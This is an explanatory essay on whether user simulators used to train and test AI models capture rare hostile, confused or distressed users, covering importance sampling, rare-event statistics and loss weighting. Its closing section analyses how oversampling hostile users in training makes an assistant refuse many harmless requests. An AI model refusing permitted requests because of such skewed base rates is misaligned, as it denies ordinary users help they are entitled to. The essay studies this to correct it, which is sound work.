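# Do simulated users in training data reproduce the rare behaviour that matters for safety?

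## Simulated users, and why rare behaviour matters for safety

A user simulator is a program that writes the user's side of a conversation with an AI assistant. The program is now usually a large language model, like the assistant, instructed to behave like a person who wants something. Before releasing a new assistant, developers have it talk to thousands of simulated users to see how it behaves. They also train assistants on such conversations, rewarding the replies they want more of. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) describes simulators as common in interactive benchmarks and increasingly common in post-training, the stage at which a developer turns a general text-predicting model into an assistant.

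Simulated users are attractive partly because conversations with people are expensive to collect and hard to reproduce. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, add that simulation avoids the risks of exposing people to a half-trained model. Avoiding those risks matters most for the users that safety research focuses on. For example, letting suicidal people talk to an untested assistant to see how it treats them could harm them.

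Most chatbot users want something ordinary, such as a letter rewritten or some code fixed. A small share want to do harm, have badly misunderstood something, or are in crisis, and an assistant's worst failures are likely to occur in conversations with them. So it matters a lot whether simulated data includes such people, and how many.

### From a written goal to a graded transcript

To set up a simulated conversation, a person or another model writes down what the user is trying to achieve, called the intent, and often adds a persona with an age, a temperament and some background. Suh and colleagues got their intents by having a language model read conversations in WildChat, a public collection of about a million chats between people and chatbots, and summarise what each person wanted.

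The description then goes into the simulator's prompt. In *UserSimCRS v2* (2025), a toolkit for testing conversational recommender systems, the prompt contains the task, an optional persona, the user's information need and the conversation so far. The simulator writes one message from this prompt. The assistant replies, both messages are added to the history, and the simulator writes again.

*SimulatorArena* (2025), a benchmark built on maths tutoring and document writing, formalises the loop between simulator and assistant. At turn t the simulator draws its message from a probability distribution π_u(· | I_u, S_u, H_{t−1}), where I_u is information about the user, S_u describes the user's writing style, and H_{t−1} is the conversation so far. The assistant draws its reply from a distribution that depends on the history and the new message but not on I_u or S_u. It therefore has to infer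 what the user wants from the messages, as it would with a real user.

A simulator also needs a rule for ending the conversation. Suh and colleagues end it when the simulator produces a special end marker or after five exchanges, a limit that covers 91% of WildChat conversations. *UserSimCRS v2* offers a variant that uses a second prompt before each message to decide whether the user would continue. A five-exchange limit cuts short the longest conversations, so it can miss problems that take longer to appear.

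The last part is the grader, a model or person that labels the result. Suh and colleagues give two language models the whole conversation and the intent that the assistant never saw, and each model gives a score from 0 to 10. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models describes the same loop with dangerous or vulnerable users. Policy experts specify a synthetic user's persona, objectives and tactics, an older Claude model writes that user's messages, and a rubric for each area of risk is used to judge whether the assistant behaved appropriately throughout.

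An invented example shows how much the simulator's side of a conversation matters. The simulated user's intent is "find out whether I can take ibuprofen with my blood pressure tablets". A cooperative simulated user opens with, "Hi, I'm 71 and take 10 mg of lisinopril daily. Is it safe to add ibuprofen for a sore knee?" The assistant explains that the two drugs can interact and asks about kidney problems. The simulated user reports none, thanks the assistant, promises to ask a pharmacist and ends the chat.

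A confused person with the same intent might write, "can i have the white ones with the other ones". When the assistant asks which tablets these are, the person replies, "the knee ones. you said yesterday it was fine." There was no conversation yesterday, and the person hasn't named either drug. The assistant now has to identify two medicines and correct a false memory without making the person impatient, and casual reassurance could do real harm. The first version required neither skill, though both conversations would appear under the same heading in a log of intents.

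### Measuring an assistant and training one

To estimate how often an assistant will do harm after release, a tester needs to know what share of users behave in each way and how often the assistant fails with those users. Multiplying the two figures for each behaviour and adding the results gives the overall failure rate. For this estimate, simulated users must show each behaviour as often as real users do, or the tester must know the real shares and correct for them.

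Most safety tests measure only the second quantity. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in the OpenAI paper *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, say that most evaluations give limited evidence about how often bad behaviour will occur in deployment, because their coverage is insufficient, their cases are unrepresentative, and models can generally recognise them as tests. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), is a typical large evaluation. They ran ten models through 48,540 six-turn conversations with simulated teenagers and adults, covering 809 metrics, and a language model judged the transcripts. The models avoided harm in 53.1% of the evaluations that tested for it. That figure is useful for comparing models and finding weak spots, but it does not mean that nearly half of real conversations do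 harm, because the scenarios give simulated users adversarial goals and deliberately put the models under pressure.

Training data, unlike data for measurement, must contain each behaviour often enough for an assistant to learn from it. If one user in a thousand hints at self-harm, 10,000 training conversations at the true frequency contain about ten such hints. A developer may reasonably raise that to a thousand for training, at some risk that the assistant will see distress where there is none, but the same change would invalidate a measurement.

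According to Suh and colleagues, an assistant trained with predictable simulated users risks fitting itself to a narrow range of the conversations it will later have. In reinforcement learning, where a model improves by acting and collecting rewards, the user is the part of the environment that determines what happens after each reply. A language model playing a user responds predictably, while people rephrase confusingly, skip steps and get frustrated. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* that assistants generalise poorly to underrepresented users because simulators lack diversity.

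### What belongs to the tail

For safety purposes, the tail consists of rare user behaviours that have serious consequences when the assistant handles them badly. Writing only in rhyming couplets is rare but harmless, so it doesn't count. The tail has three main parts, and a simulator could plausibly fail on each for a different reason.

Hostile users want help with something harmful and usually hide their purpose. In Anthropic's tests of influence operations, simulated users ask for what looks like routine work, such as debugging code or editing copy, and gradually reveal a deceptive purpose over several turns. The simulator's own safety training may make these users hard to simulate, because a model that has learned to refuse harmful requests might write a half-hearted attacker or one who admits the harmful purpose in the first message.

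Another reason confusion is hard to simulate is that the simulator starts with a clear statement of what the user wants, which a confused person doesn't have. Suh and colleagues note that real users' intents are typically underspecified at first and can only be partly expressed in any single message. To simulate a confused user well, the simulator has to write as if it lacked information that is in its prompt.

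Users in distress may never say so. In December 2025, Anthropic described how it tests responses to suicide and self-harm, using synthetic messages that cover clear risk, benign requests and ambiguous cases. The ambiguous cases include fiction, research and indirect expressions of distress. Explicitness is the likely obstacle to simulating indirect distress. Phan and colleagues observe that developers optimise assistant models to be helpful and explicit, while real users may be ambiguous, impatient or uncooperative. If such a model plays a despairing person by announcing the despair, the assistant no longer has to do the hardest part of its job, which is noticing that the person is in despair.

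Whether a user states a risk openly or discloses it slowly could make a large difference to how a model responds. Without its product instructions, Claude Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 99.3% of single messages that posed a potential risk of suicide or self-harm, but behaved appropriately throughout only 60% of longer simulated conversations on the subject. With the instructions it uses on Anthropic's consumer site, the second figure rose to 94%. The two tests use different rubrics, so the gap only suggests that a developer would learn little from a dataset of blunt one-line cries for help.

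### The arithmetic of rare events

Suppose a failure occurs in a fraction p of conversations, and a tester runs n of them independently. The chance that one conversation goes well is 1 − p, the chance that all of them do is (1 − p)^n, and so the chance of seeing the failure at least once is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a model fails in one conversation in a thousand (p = 0.001), a tester who runs 500 conversations has a 39% chance of seeing at least one failure, so they will most likely see none. With 5,000 conversations the chance rises to 99.3%, and the tester should expect about five failures.

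The same reasoning gives an upper limit on the failure rate p when n conversations have produced no failure. At the usual 95% level, the limit is the value of p for which (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and for small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it, for samples above about 30, to surgeons whose patients had not yet had a particular complication. Drug regulators rely on it too. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, warns that the absence of an adverse event in a trial does not mean the drug is free of adverse events.

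So 500 clean conversations are consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.6%, six times the true rate in the example. With 5,000, the bound falls to 0.06%, low enough to exclude a rate of one in a thousand. For a product with a million conversations a day, a 0.06% failure rate would still mean 600 failures daily.

Tests of specific dangers are often far smaller than this. The influence-operations suite has sixteen scenarios with ten conversations each. Ten is too few for the 3/n shortcut, but by the exact calculation, 1 − 0.05^(1/10), a scenario with no failures in ten conversations could still have a failure rate as high as 26%. On the longer self-harm conversations, Fable 5.1 scored 60% and its predecessor Mythos 5 scored 54%, but Anthropic reports a margin of 14 percentage points either way for each, so the data don't show which is better.

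This also assumes that the tester draws conversations from the population of interest. If five thousand conversations with simulated users contain no failures, that puts an upper limit on the failure rate among simulated users. If the simulator never produces a distressed user, the test can't measure the failure rate among distressed people, no matter how many conversations it includes.

### Coverage and frequency matching

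A distribution's support is the set of behaviours to which it gives a probability above zero. Coverage is the degree to which simulated data includes every behaviour that real users show, however rare or common. Frequency matching also requires each behaviour to occur as often as it does among real users. A finite dataset can lack coverage even when every behaviour is in the simulator's support. For example, if a simulator writes a distressed user once in a million conversations, a set of 5,000 conversations has only a 0.5% chance of containing one.

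The invented figures below describe a population of real users and two simulators. The last column shows how often an assistant fails with each kind of user.

| Behaviour | Real users | Simulator A | Simulator B | Assistant's failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | 99.4% | 99.8% | 25% | 0% |
| Hostile | 0.3% | 0.2% | 25% | 10% |
| Dangerously confused | 0.2% | 0% | 25% | 20% |
| Distressed | 0.1% | 0% | 25% | 30% |

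With real users, this assistant fails in 0.1% of conversations. A test with simulator A would put the rate at 0.02%, five times too low, and would find no failures with confused or distressed users because A leaves out both groups. Simulator B gives a rate of 15%, which is far too high to use as a forecast. But B includes every group, so a developer can train on its conversations, and anyone who knows each group's real share can reweight the results to get the correct rate. Reweighting can't fill the gap in A's results, because they contain no data on confused or distressed users.

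Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Generators*, argue for B's priorities. They write that outliers often cause the critical failures in stress-testing, and that a method that aims to match frequencies is insensitive to outliers because they are so rare. If a synthetic population covers the full support, one can resample it afterwards to fit any target. They acknowledge that nobody knows the true support of human attitudes, so they use questionnaire answers to measure coverage only along axes chosen in advance. The population can still lack a behaviour that no axis measures, and a persona that reports hostility on a five-point scale may still write polite messages.

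Simulator A is the more worrying of the two because it looks realistic. Its proportions overlap with those of real users by 99.6%. If human raters compared 100 random real transcripts with 100 from A, they would probably see no distressed user in either sample, since the real sample has about a 90% chance of containing none.

Formal measures of how well simulated users match real ones can also give little weight to rare behaviour. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) sort real and simulated conversations into 500 clusters of similar behaviour and compare the share of each that falls in every cluster. They distinguish low precision, where a simulator shows behaviour that is rare among real users, from low recall, where it misses behaviour that is common among them. They measure recall with the forward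 Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over clusters c of P(c) × log(P(c)/Q(c)), where P is the real share and Q the simulated one. Because P(c) weights each term, a behaviour counts roughly in proportion to how common it is among real users.

The distressed users from the table would account for five of the 5,000 real conversations that Mehri and colleagues use for each task. If those five had their own cluster and the simulator produced none like them, the formula's score would rise by about 0.008, given the small constant that the method adds to keep the logarithm finite. That is less than the difference between two samples of real users, which is 0.025 on coding tasks and 0.016 on writing.

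## Theory: what reweighting can and cannot repair

The reweighting that corrects simulator B's results is a case of importance sampling, which estimates an average over one distribution using samples from another. Developers use it whenever they reweight the intents in a simulated dataset to match real use.

### The identity and the support condition

Let p(u) be the probability that a real user produces conversation u, and q(u) the probability that the simulator does. Let f(u) be whatever the tester wants to average, for instance 1 if the assistant fails in that conversation and 0 if it doesn't. The failure rate among real users is

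E_p[f] = Σ p(u) × f(u).

Multiplying and dividing each term by q(u) leaves the sum unchanged:

E_p[f] = Σ q(u) × [p(u)/q(u)] × f(u) = E_q[f × p/q].

The right-hand side is an average over simulated conversations, each weighted by p(u)/q(u). This ratio is the importance weight, w(u), and q is the proposal distribution. To estimate the average from n simulated conversations, the tester adds up w × f and divides by n.

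For simulator B, a hostile conversation gets a weight of 0.3%/25% = 0.012, a confused one 0.008, a distressed one 0.004 and an ordinary one about 3.98. The weighted failure rate is 25% × (10% × 0.012 + 20% × 0.008 + 30% × 0.004) = 0.1%, which matches the true rate.

Reweighting divides by q(u), so the simulator must give some probability to every conversation for which p(u) × f(u) isn't zero. This is the support condition. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) notes that a tester who wants the probability of one event needs the condition to hold only where that event can happen. For example, a tester can still measure failures in medical conversations with a simulator that never writes poetry requests.

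Simulator A does not meet the condition. Reweighting gives its hostile users a weight of 1.5, which raises its estimate only from 0.02% to 0.03%. Paglieri and colleagues' advice to cover the full support first and resample later depends on the same condition.

### Variance and effective sample size

An estimate that is right on average can still be badly wrong in a single test. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, give its variance as

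(1/n) × (E_p[f² × w] − E_p[f]²).

The variance depends on an average over real users that includes the weight. It is large when real users often produce conversations that the simulator rarely writes, because those conversations have large weights. Owen (2018) warns in the lecture slides *Monte Carlo* that importance sampling can make an intractable problem easy but can also give infinite variance.

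A common summary of the damage is the effective sample size,

(Σw)² / Σw².

This equals n if all n weights are equal, and about 1 if one weight is far larger than the rest combined. Elvira (2018) explains that the quantity derives from the ratio of the variance of an estimate from plain sampling to that of an estimate from weighted samples. But the formula above does not depend on f, so its result can be too high or too low.

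Simulator B, for example, measures the failure rate about 140 times more efficiently than real data, because all the failures in the example happen in the conversations that B oversamples. Ten thousand of its conversations give a standard error of about 0.003 percentage points, against 0.03 for ten thousand real ones. Yet B looks four times worse than real data when judged by effective sample size, which is only about 2,500 because three quarters of its conversations carry almost no weight.

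This advantage is fragile. If one ordinary request in 10,000 also ended in failure, each of those failures would have a weight of nearly 4 in the estimate, and B would be less than three times as efficient as real data.

### One crisis intent at four different shares

Suppose 0.1% of real users come to an assistant in a crisis, and the assistant fails 30% of them. Crises then contribute 0.03 percentage points to the overall failure rate. A tester has 10,000 conversations and knows the real share of crises. The table shows what happens at different shares of crisis conversations in the data, assuming for now that simulated people in crisis behave exactly like real ones.

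| Crisis share in the data | Crisis conversations | Weight of each | Effective sample size | Typical error in the 0.03 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 0.01 | about 9,000 | 0.002 |
| 0.1% (as in life) | 10 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.017 |
| 0.01% | 1 | 10 | about 9,900 | 0.055 |
| 0% | 0 | none | 10,000 | always 0.03 too low |

In the first row, the 1,000 crisis conversations have a weight of 0.01 each and the other 9,000 have a weight of 1.11 each, so the effective sample size is 10,000² / (1,000 × 0.01² + 9,000 × 1.11²) ≈ 9,000. The tester loses about a tenth of the effective sample size for studying ordinary users and gets a hundred times as many crisis conversations to study.

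At a share of 0.01%, the 10,000 conversations contain one crisis on average. If there is exactly one and the assistant handles it well, the tester concludes that crises contribute nothing to the failure rate; if the assistant handles it badly, the tester concludes that they contribute 0.1 points, more than three times the true figure. There is also a 37% chance that the sample contains no crisis. Beh and colleagues prove more generally that if a proposal makes an event far rarer than it really is, there are sample sizes at which plain sampling already gives a reliable estimate and importance sampling doesn't.

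When the simulated data contains no crisis conversations, there is nothing to reweight. The effective sample size is still 10,000, the maximum, because it measures how uneven the weights are across the whole sample, and a missing intent doesn't make them uneven. It is also higher with one crisis conversation than with a thousand. A tester who cares about crises should compute it within that intent, where the four rows give 1,000, 10, 1 and 0.

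Mixing in real data formally satisfies the support condition. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applies importance sampling to models' outputs and mixes the target model into the proposal for this reason. A developer with access to logs could make one in ten conversations real. Then q would be at least a tenth of p everywhere, so no weight could exceed 10. But the 1,000 real conversations would contain about one crisis. If the simulator never produces any, the result is the same as in the 0.01% row.

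### Taming the weights

Testers often self-normalise, dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by n, which helps when they know the weights only up to a constant factor. The estimate becomes a ratio of two random quantities, which makes it slightly biased, though Elvira notes that the bias quickly vanishes as the sample grows. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri point out in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* (2010) that each normalised weight is at most 1, but a single one can still outweigh all the others together.

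Self-normalising also removes a useful warning sign. In the last row of the table, each conversation has a weight of 0.999, so the weights add up to 9,990 instead of 10,000. The shortfall of ten corresponds to the missing crisis conversations. Dividing by the sum hides this shortfall by scaling up the weights of the ordinary conversations.

Another remedy is clipping, which replaces every weight above some limit with the limit. In the 0.01% row, clipping at 5 makes the crisis conversation count half as much as it should, so the estimate is too low by 0.015 points on average. The standard deviation also halves, from 0.055 points to 0.027, and the typical error from bias and variance together is 0.031. This is smaller than the error without clipping, but still too large to be useful when the quantity being estimated is 0.03. With a million conversations, the unclipped estimate has a typical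 error of 0.0055 points, while the clipped estimate's error remains about 0.015 because more data doesn't reduce bias.

The direction of this bias is a problem for safety work, because large weights belong to behaviour that the simulator shows too rarely, and clipping always reduces that behaviour's influence. Cortes and colleagues tried clipping on an artificial classification task. It made no difference until they capped the largest 1% of the weights, and then performance got worse. They expect clipping to help less when the large weights are correct than when they come from estimation errors. Averaging the weights within quantiles, a milder way of evening them out, made learning converge faster than using the raw weights.

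### What weights on intents leave untouched

So far the simulated people in crisis have behaved like real ones. Dropping that assumption exposes the main limit of intent reweighting. The distribution of real conversations is a sum over intents i,

p(u) = Σ p(i) × p(u|i),

where p(i) is the share of users with that intent and p(u|i) is how such users behave. The simulator has its own versions, q(i) and q(u|i). If each conversation has one intent, its correct weight is a product:

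w = [p(i)/q(i)] × [p(u|i)/q(u|i)].

Intent reweighting uses the first factor and sets the second to 1. The result is an average over simulated users whose intents occur in the same proportions as real people's, but who express those intents the way the simulator does.

Suppose that 80% of real people in crisis only hint at it, and that the assistant fails 40% of them and 5% of those who say it openly. Its true failure rate in crises is 33%. A simulator whose users hint only 2% of the time would put the rate at 5.7%. Reweighting the conversations so that crises make up their true share, 0.1%, would then put the contribution of crises to the overall failure rate at 0.0057 percentage points instead of the true 0.033. Generating ten times as many crisis conversations with the same simulator would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong rate.

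Training has the same problem. If a developer asks this simulator for 1,000 crisis conversations, about 980 will contain an open declaration and about 20 will contain only a hint. The developer has raised the share of conversations with this intent a hundredfold but still has few examples of the hard case.

One fix is to split the intent into open and hinted crises and weight them separately. This can correct the balance between the two, but only if someone has thought of the distinction, can label it in both real and simulated conversations, and can estimate how common each kind is in real ones. Even then, the simulator's hints may be unlike those of real people, and changing the weight of hinted crises as a whole would not correct that.

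Some sampling methods correct both levels. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) divides a classifier's inputs into groups, weights each group by its real share, and also weights the examples inside each group. The support condition must hold inside every group, so covering the groups isn't enough. On a small breast-cancer dataset, importance sampling alone did slightly worse than random sampling, while the combined method was 1.65 times as efficient. On a set of handwritten digits, importance sampling alone did better than the combined method. In both cases, the researchers draw from a pool of real inputs and choose the sampling probabilities, so they can calculate every weight. But a developer who works with simulated users doesn't know p(u|i), because data from real people doesn't include the probability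 of each message they might have written.

With real logs, the developer could estimate the missing factor by training a classifier to tell real conversations from simulated ones, using equal numbers of each. If the classifier gives a conversation a 20% chance of being real, its estimated weight is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The method fails if the classifier can always tell the two apart, because every simulated conversation then gets a weight close to zero, leaving nothing to average.

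### The price of correcting whole conversations

Chatterjee and Diaconis worked out how many samples such a correction takes. Their answer depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence that Mehri and colleagues used, taken here over whole conversations instead of clusters. It is then the average logarithm of a real conversation's weight, measured in nats. If the divergence is L, the required sample is roughly

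n ≈ e^L.

A typical real conversation has a weight of about e^L, so the simulator writes it about e^L times less often than real users do. Far fewer than e^L samples will probably include no conversations of that kind, while far more will include enough for the average to settle. The theorem is sharp only when the logarithm of the weight varies little around its mean compared with L, which Chatterjee and Diaconis say is fairly common in large systems. The variance formula usually gives an even larger required sample size. According to *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026), a paper on sampling rare events, this is because a few huge weights dominate the variance, whereas taking logarithms before averaging reduces their influence.

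In a conversation, L grows with every turn. The probability of the whole exchange is the product of the user's and the assistant's probabilities for each message. The assistant is the same with real and simulated users, so its factors cancel in p/q, and the logarithm turns the product of the user's factors into a sum. If the simulator's messages differ from real ones by an average of 1 nat per turn, ten turns give L = 10.

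At 1 nat per turn, a one-turn conversation needs about 3 samples, a five-turn conversation about 150 and a ten-turn conversation about 22,000. At 2 nats per turn, ten turns need about 485 million. One nat is not a large gap for a message, since a twenty-word message reaches it if the real user is, on average, 5% more likely than the simulator to write each word.

The same arithmetic shows how much a developer gains by raising the share of an intent. Suppose that the question is how an assistant treats people in crisis. An identity that Beh and colleagues use in one of their proofs splits the relevant divergence into two parts, one for how often the simulator writes crises and one for how differently it writes them. The required sample becomes

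n ≈ [1/q(crisis)] × e^(L within crises).

Real conversations have no gap, so an estimate needs about 1,000 of them, enough to expect one crisis. The figures here are orders of magnitude for where an estimate begins to work, and a precise one takes more. A simulator with a gap of 10 nats within crises needs 22 million conversations if it writes crises at their real frequency of 0.1%. Raising their share to 10% cuts this to 220,000, and writing nothing but crises still leaves 22,000. Changing the mix of intents can shrink only the first factor, which comes from the rarity of crises, and the remaining 22,000 comes from the gap within them.

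Beh and colleagues also prove that a reliable estimate for a rare event requires many examples of it, but that many examples are not always enough. The exact condition is that the weight a real example of the event would carry must be small compared with the sample size. Thousands of simulated crises don't meet this condition if the simulator hardly ever writes the kind that real people have.

Correcting only the shares of intents requires far fewer conversations. For simulator B, the divergence between its four categories and the real ones is about 1.3 nats, so a handful of conversations would satisfy the formula, but only because this method corrects so little. Weighting whole conversations would correct everything, but it would require so many conversations that few developers could obtain them, even if they knew the weights.

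A sample that is too small often shows no sign of it. Chatterjee and Diaconis simulated 100 tosses of a fair coin and reweighted them to represent a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, which requires a sample in the thousands or more. The standard deviation they estimated from the weights was fairly small throughout, even at sample sizes where the estimate was plainly wrong. The rare tosses with enormous weights hadn't come up yet, so nothing in the sample pointed to a large variance.

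They suggest trusting the estimate if the largest single weight is less than, say, 1% of the total weight. They also give a case where this check fails. A sampler picks evenly among N outcomes, while the real distribution puts about half its probability on just one of them. Until that outcome comes up, every weight is exactly ½ and the sample looks ideal. A simulator that produces some common real behaviour only once in a million conversations would pass the check for the same reason.

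### Weights in the training loss

To train on reweighted data, a developer multiplies each example's loss by its weight and minimises the average,

(1/n) × Σ w(u) × loss(u).

Cortes and colleagues asked how well this average predicts a model's loss on the real distribution. For a loss between 0 and 1, weights no larger than M and a model fixed in advance, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ

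real loss ≤ weighted loss + 2M × ln(1/δ)/(3n) + √(2 × E_q[w²] × ln(1/δ)/n).

The last term usually dominates. It depends on n divided by E_q[w²], which for large samples is the effective sample size, so uneven weights hurt a learner about as much as they hurt a tester. When the weights have no upper limit, a guarantee still holds if E_q[w²] is finite, but the error shrinks more slowly, as n^(−3/8) instead of n^(−1/2).

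To show what happens when the condition fails, they trained classifiers on data with a narrower spread than the target data. When the spread was 0.75 times the target's, importance weighting worked fairly quickly. When it was 0.3 times, the error was still close to 50%, no better than guessing, after 5,000 examples, because a few extreme points had nearly all the influence.

Even a good value of this bound, though, guarantees very little about the tail. With 10,000 conversations and a crisis share of 10%, the extra terms come to about 2.6 percentage points at 95% confidence. Crises make up 0.1% of real use, so an assistant could fail in all of them and add only 0.1 percentage points to its real loss. A developer who wants good behaviour in crises therefore has to weight them above their true frequency.

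Developers can reweight rare examples by increasing their weight in the loss or by showing them more often. *Upsample or Upweight?* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proves that the two methods are equivalent if every training step uses the full dataset, but they differ with the small random batches used in real training. With batches of 100 conversations, an intent with a 0.1% share and a weight of 100 is absent from about nine batches in ten. When it does appear, a single conversation counts about as much as the rest of the batch combined. If the intent is instead upsampled to 10%, each batch contains about ten conversations with it. Li and colleagues found that, for languages with little training data, models learn faster with upsampling but overfit more easily. They suggest starting with heavy upsampling and reducing it later.

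Upsampling ten crisis conversations to a thousand leads to overfitting because it repeats each one a hundred times. A simulator has an advantage over copying because it can write new conversations, but it draws them all from its own distribution, q(u|i).

### When the weights stop mattering

In large neural networks, the effect of weighting the loss can disappear as training continues. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs with 5,000 pictures of each. They weighted one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other and went through the data 1,000 times. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many pictures a network classified as dogs. By the end, most of the weights they tried gave results indistinguishable from those of unweighted training.

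Weights lose their influence as training continues because a large network can fit every training example. Once it classifies them all correctly, it keeps lowering its loss by becoming more confident. Let an example's margin m be its distance on the correct side of the decision boundary. For typical losses, an example with weight w and margin m contributes about w × e^(−m) to the loss, which equals e^(−(m − ln w)). A weight of 256 therefore has the same effect as reducing the margin by ln 256 ≈ 5.5. As training continues, the margins grow without limit and 5.5 becomes negligible. The boundary's final position depends on the examples nearest to it, whatever their weights.

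Removing examples did have a lasting effect. When Byrd and Lipton deleted part of one class, the networks favoured the other, and weighting the loss to compensate didn't restore the balance. They suggest that the final solution may depend on where the training examples lie, not how densely. If that carries over to assistants, whether a kind of behaviour is in the data matters more than the weight it gets. L2 regularisation, which penalises large network parameters, restored some of the loss weights' effect, but the size of that effect then depends on the strength of the penalty, which has nothing to do with the users.

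Later work explains this result and shows that it holds only in some cases. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, prove for linear models that when the data can be perfectly separated, weights change how fast training converges but not the model it converges to. When the data can't be separated, the weights also affect the final model. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) cites findings that larger models respond less to loss weights than smaller ones, and that losses that change the margins can succeed where plain weights fail.

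Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) studied the early phase of training in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*. They trained a small network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. With the ordinary loss, the network could tell the two common digits apart by step 40 but the two rare ones only at step 183. With weights, it made balanced progress on all four by step 70. In their theoretical model, training reaches the same end point with or without weights, so the weights help only if training stops before then.

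Most fine-tuning of language models stops early. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to recognise paraphrases. With the more extreme weights, the proportion of pairs it called paraphrases took over 100 passes through the data to settle, while the usual practice was three or four. Conversation data is also hard to separate in Xu and colleagues' sense, because the same message can have many good replies and a model can't assign all of them a probability near 1. So intent weights probably affect an assistant in ordinary fine-tuning, but their effect will vary with the length of training, and a weight of 10 won't reliably make the assistant treat an intent as ten times as common.

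### Recent results on language models

Most experiments on language models use weights learned by an algorithm, and the results are mixed. *Filter-then-Weight* (2026) tests a method that first selects training examples and then weights them. The weighting step helped a small Llama model only when the calculation accounted for how the optimiser rescales each update, and otherwise it made results worse. When the method allowed negative weights, training diverged within a few hundred steps.

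Fine-tuning can erode a model's safety training even when the new data looks harmless. To prevent this, *Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment* (2026) learns a weight for each example, giving high weights to those that resemble a small trusted set and low weights to those that resemble a public collection of harmful examples. It measures resemblance on the user's message and the assistant's reply together, then trains on only the highest-weighted examples, using a weighted loss. The resulting models were safer and performed competitively on their tasks.

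The filtering step may remove rare users from the data. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes data selection as a hard form of reweighting that gives discarded examples a weight of zero. A conversation in which a hostile user asks for something dangerous and gets a good refusal has half its text in common with the harmful collection. If a filter drops the conversation because of that overlap, the developer loses an example of the behaviour that safety training needs, and later reweighting cannot restore it.

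## Theory: hostile intent and changed base rates

A developer who keeps hostile users in the training data still has to decide how many to include. Impatient or uncooperative users with harmless aims don't count as hostile. The number of hostile users affects harmless users too, because both can send the same message. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of someone who asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display. That person might be planning a July 4th party, doing a school project or building explosives. A model can't tell which from the message alone, so the right reply depends partly on how common each kind of person is.

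### One request at two base rates

Suppose that 20% of hostile users send a certain request and 1% of harmless users do, so a hostile user is 20 times as likely to send it. If 0.1% of a million users are hostile, 200 of the 1,000 hostile users and 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless users send the request. Only about 2% of the senders are hostile, so refusing them all would turn away about 50 harmless users for each hostile one.

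Now take a training set of 10,000 simulated users, half of them hostile. The request comes from 1,000 hostile users and 50 harmless ones, so 95% of the senders are hostile. Each group behaves exactly as before, and only the proportion of hostile users has changed.

Bayes' rule gives the same result in one line. If the odds of something with probability p are p/(1 − p), then

odds of hostility given the request = likelihood ratio × odds of hostility beforehand.

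The likelihood ratio is 20 in both cases. With real users, the odds of hostile intent are 20 × 0.001/0.999 ≈ 0.02, a probability of about 2%. In the training set, the odds are 20 × 1 = 20, a probability of about 95%.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which lets a developer remove one base rate and put in another. If s is the hostile share in training and r is the real one,

corrected log-odds = model's log-odds − ln[s/(1 − s)] + ln[r/(1 − r)].

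In the example, this gives 3.0 − 0 − 6.9 = −3.9, which again corresponds to 2%. Importance weights on the two intents would make the same correction during training.

Like any reweighting of intents, this correction changes only the shares, so it assumes that hostile and harmless users each write the same way in training as in real use. The formula also needs a probability. A classifier that screens messages can supply one, but an assistant only writes a reply. Assistants do seem to act on some estimate of who is asking. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026), shifting a model's internal estimate of the user's intent towards benign cut refusals of the same harmful requests from 98% to 62%. But the formula's subtraction of 6.9 can't be applied to a written refusal, so in practice much of the correction has to come from the training mix.

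### When the shift is worth keeping

Whether to refuse depends on both the corrected probability that the user is hostile, p, and the harm each kind of mistake would do. If helping a hostile user does harm H and refusing a harmless one does harm R, refusing is better when p × H > (1 − p) × R. If p is 2%, refusing is better when H is more than about 50 times R.

A model trained on an even mix, which refuses whenever it thinks hostility more likely than not, will refuse every request that is likelier from a hostile user than from a harmless one. With a real hostile share of 0.1%, this is the right policy if H is 999 times R. More generally, the cost ratio that would justify leaving the shift in place is

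[s/(1 − s)] ÷ [r/(1 − r)].

For hostile training shares of 10%, 50% and 90%, this ratio is 111, 999 and 8,991. A developer might well accept 999 to 1 for requests that could help someone make a biological weapon, but it would be absurd for requests that could help someone write an insult. Oversampling all kinds of hostile requests equally applies the same ratio to both.

In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026), whether to refuse a request depends partly on how often legitimate users would send it, how much an attacker could do with the answer and how much a defender would gain from the answer.

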